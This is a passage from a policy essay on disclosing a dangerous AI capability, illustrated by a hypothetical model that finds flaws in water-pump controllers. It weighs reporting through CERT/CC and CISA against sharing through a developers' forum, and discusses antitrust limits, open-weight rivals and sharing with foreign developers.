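3. On Monday 8 February the developer reports the flaws separately to CERT/CC, which contacts the controller's maker. The usual 45 days end on 25 March.
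4. CISA, working with WaterISAC, sends utilities a restricted notice naming the controllers and advising them to disconnect the devices from the Internet. It does not need to mention AI.
5. Some utilities act that week. Others have no one who knows where the controllers are.
6. Competing developers hear nothing unless the centre has admitted them and its staff decide to tell them. One of them could release a model with the same skill in March.

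The federal route checks the claim much better and reaches the people with vulnerable pumps, while the Forum's route reaches the companies whose next models may do the same. The developer can use both routes, though it would need to make sure all four readers had heard. The patch is only a partial remedy, because it closes the flaws this model used, and a model with the same skill may find others in another brand of controller. CERT/CC can close the case when the patch comes out, but someone still has to keep track of what models can do.

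Under the government's plan for early access, a utility that receives the model 30 days before release can test its own pumps, but it then holds the capability itself, which is more useful to a thief than any written recipe. Letting the utility use the model only on the developer's servers, with the developer keeping logs, would reduce the risk of theft. Most small utilities would still have nobody to run the tests.

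The cryptography warning of December 2026 was a real case of this kind. Anthropic said in the joint statement that the companies test models' code-breaking skills before release partly to give defenders time to act. The companies were withholding their methods and restricting access to cryptographic research, as Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

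It was relatively easy to give that warning without revealing the method of attack, because replacement standards already existed and advising people to adopt them revealed little. But the owner of a water pump may have no replacement for a vulnerable controller, and an attacker could learn where to look from a notice that names it. The two companies had also found weaknesses separately, so a developer that keeps a dangerous capability secret should not assume that its rivals will take long to reach it.

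### Rivals, outsiders and models that anyone can download

News of a dangerous capability is probably valuable enough to make even a six-member exchange worthwhile. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that a developer that hears about another's risks can improve its own safety practices. The same news also reveals how good a rival's unreleased model is.

The most useful response might also carry the greatest legal risk. If all six companies heard about the water-pump result and agreed to delay their next releases until utilities had acted, a court might see this as competitors agreeing to restrict what they sell. Each company could lawfully decide on its own to wait, but it would worry that the others might not. Clear guidance from antitrust officials would help more with this problem than a new building or information feed.

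The Forum's membership is also incomplete, even among American developers. xAI has a testing agreement with CAISI but does not belong to the Forum. Amazon and Meta are members but are not among the companies reported to have testing agreements. The Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier developers, which would help, but it has not named any.

Foreign developers are harder to include. On 16 June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. NIST lists an assessment of it that CAISI completed after the release. Officials can learn what the model can do from such an assessment, but by then the developer cannot recall the model. A report from Z.ai before release would be more useful, but there is little reason to expect one while the Forum's best-known project targets companies that copy American models.

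Sharing in the other direction is also difficult. If American testers warned a Chinese developer to check for a dangerous skill, the developer might add safeguards or withhold the weights. It might also learn that the skill was achievable and pursue it. Governments could instead pass on a general description without the test. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) proposes that the British and American AI institutes share some categories of information with their foreign counterparts, withhold others and judge the rest case by case. China was not part of the network of institutes that Thurnherr discusses, so information shared through it would reach allies first.

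Suppose that in August 2027 an outside developer releases a model with the same skill at attacking water pumps, and anyone can download it. The six members can no longer contain the danger by restricting their own products. The remaining protection depends on what the controller's maker and the utilities have done since February. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, could slow the model's spread by removing the file, but they belong to neither exchange in the example. The more likely outsiders are to catch up, the more important it is that a warning reaches the people who own the pumps.
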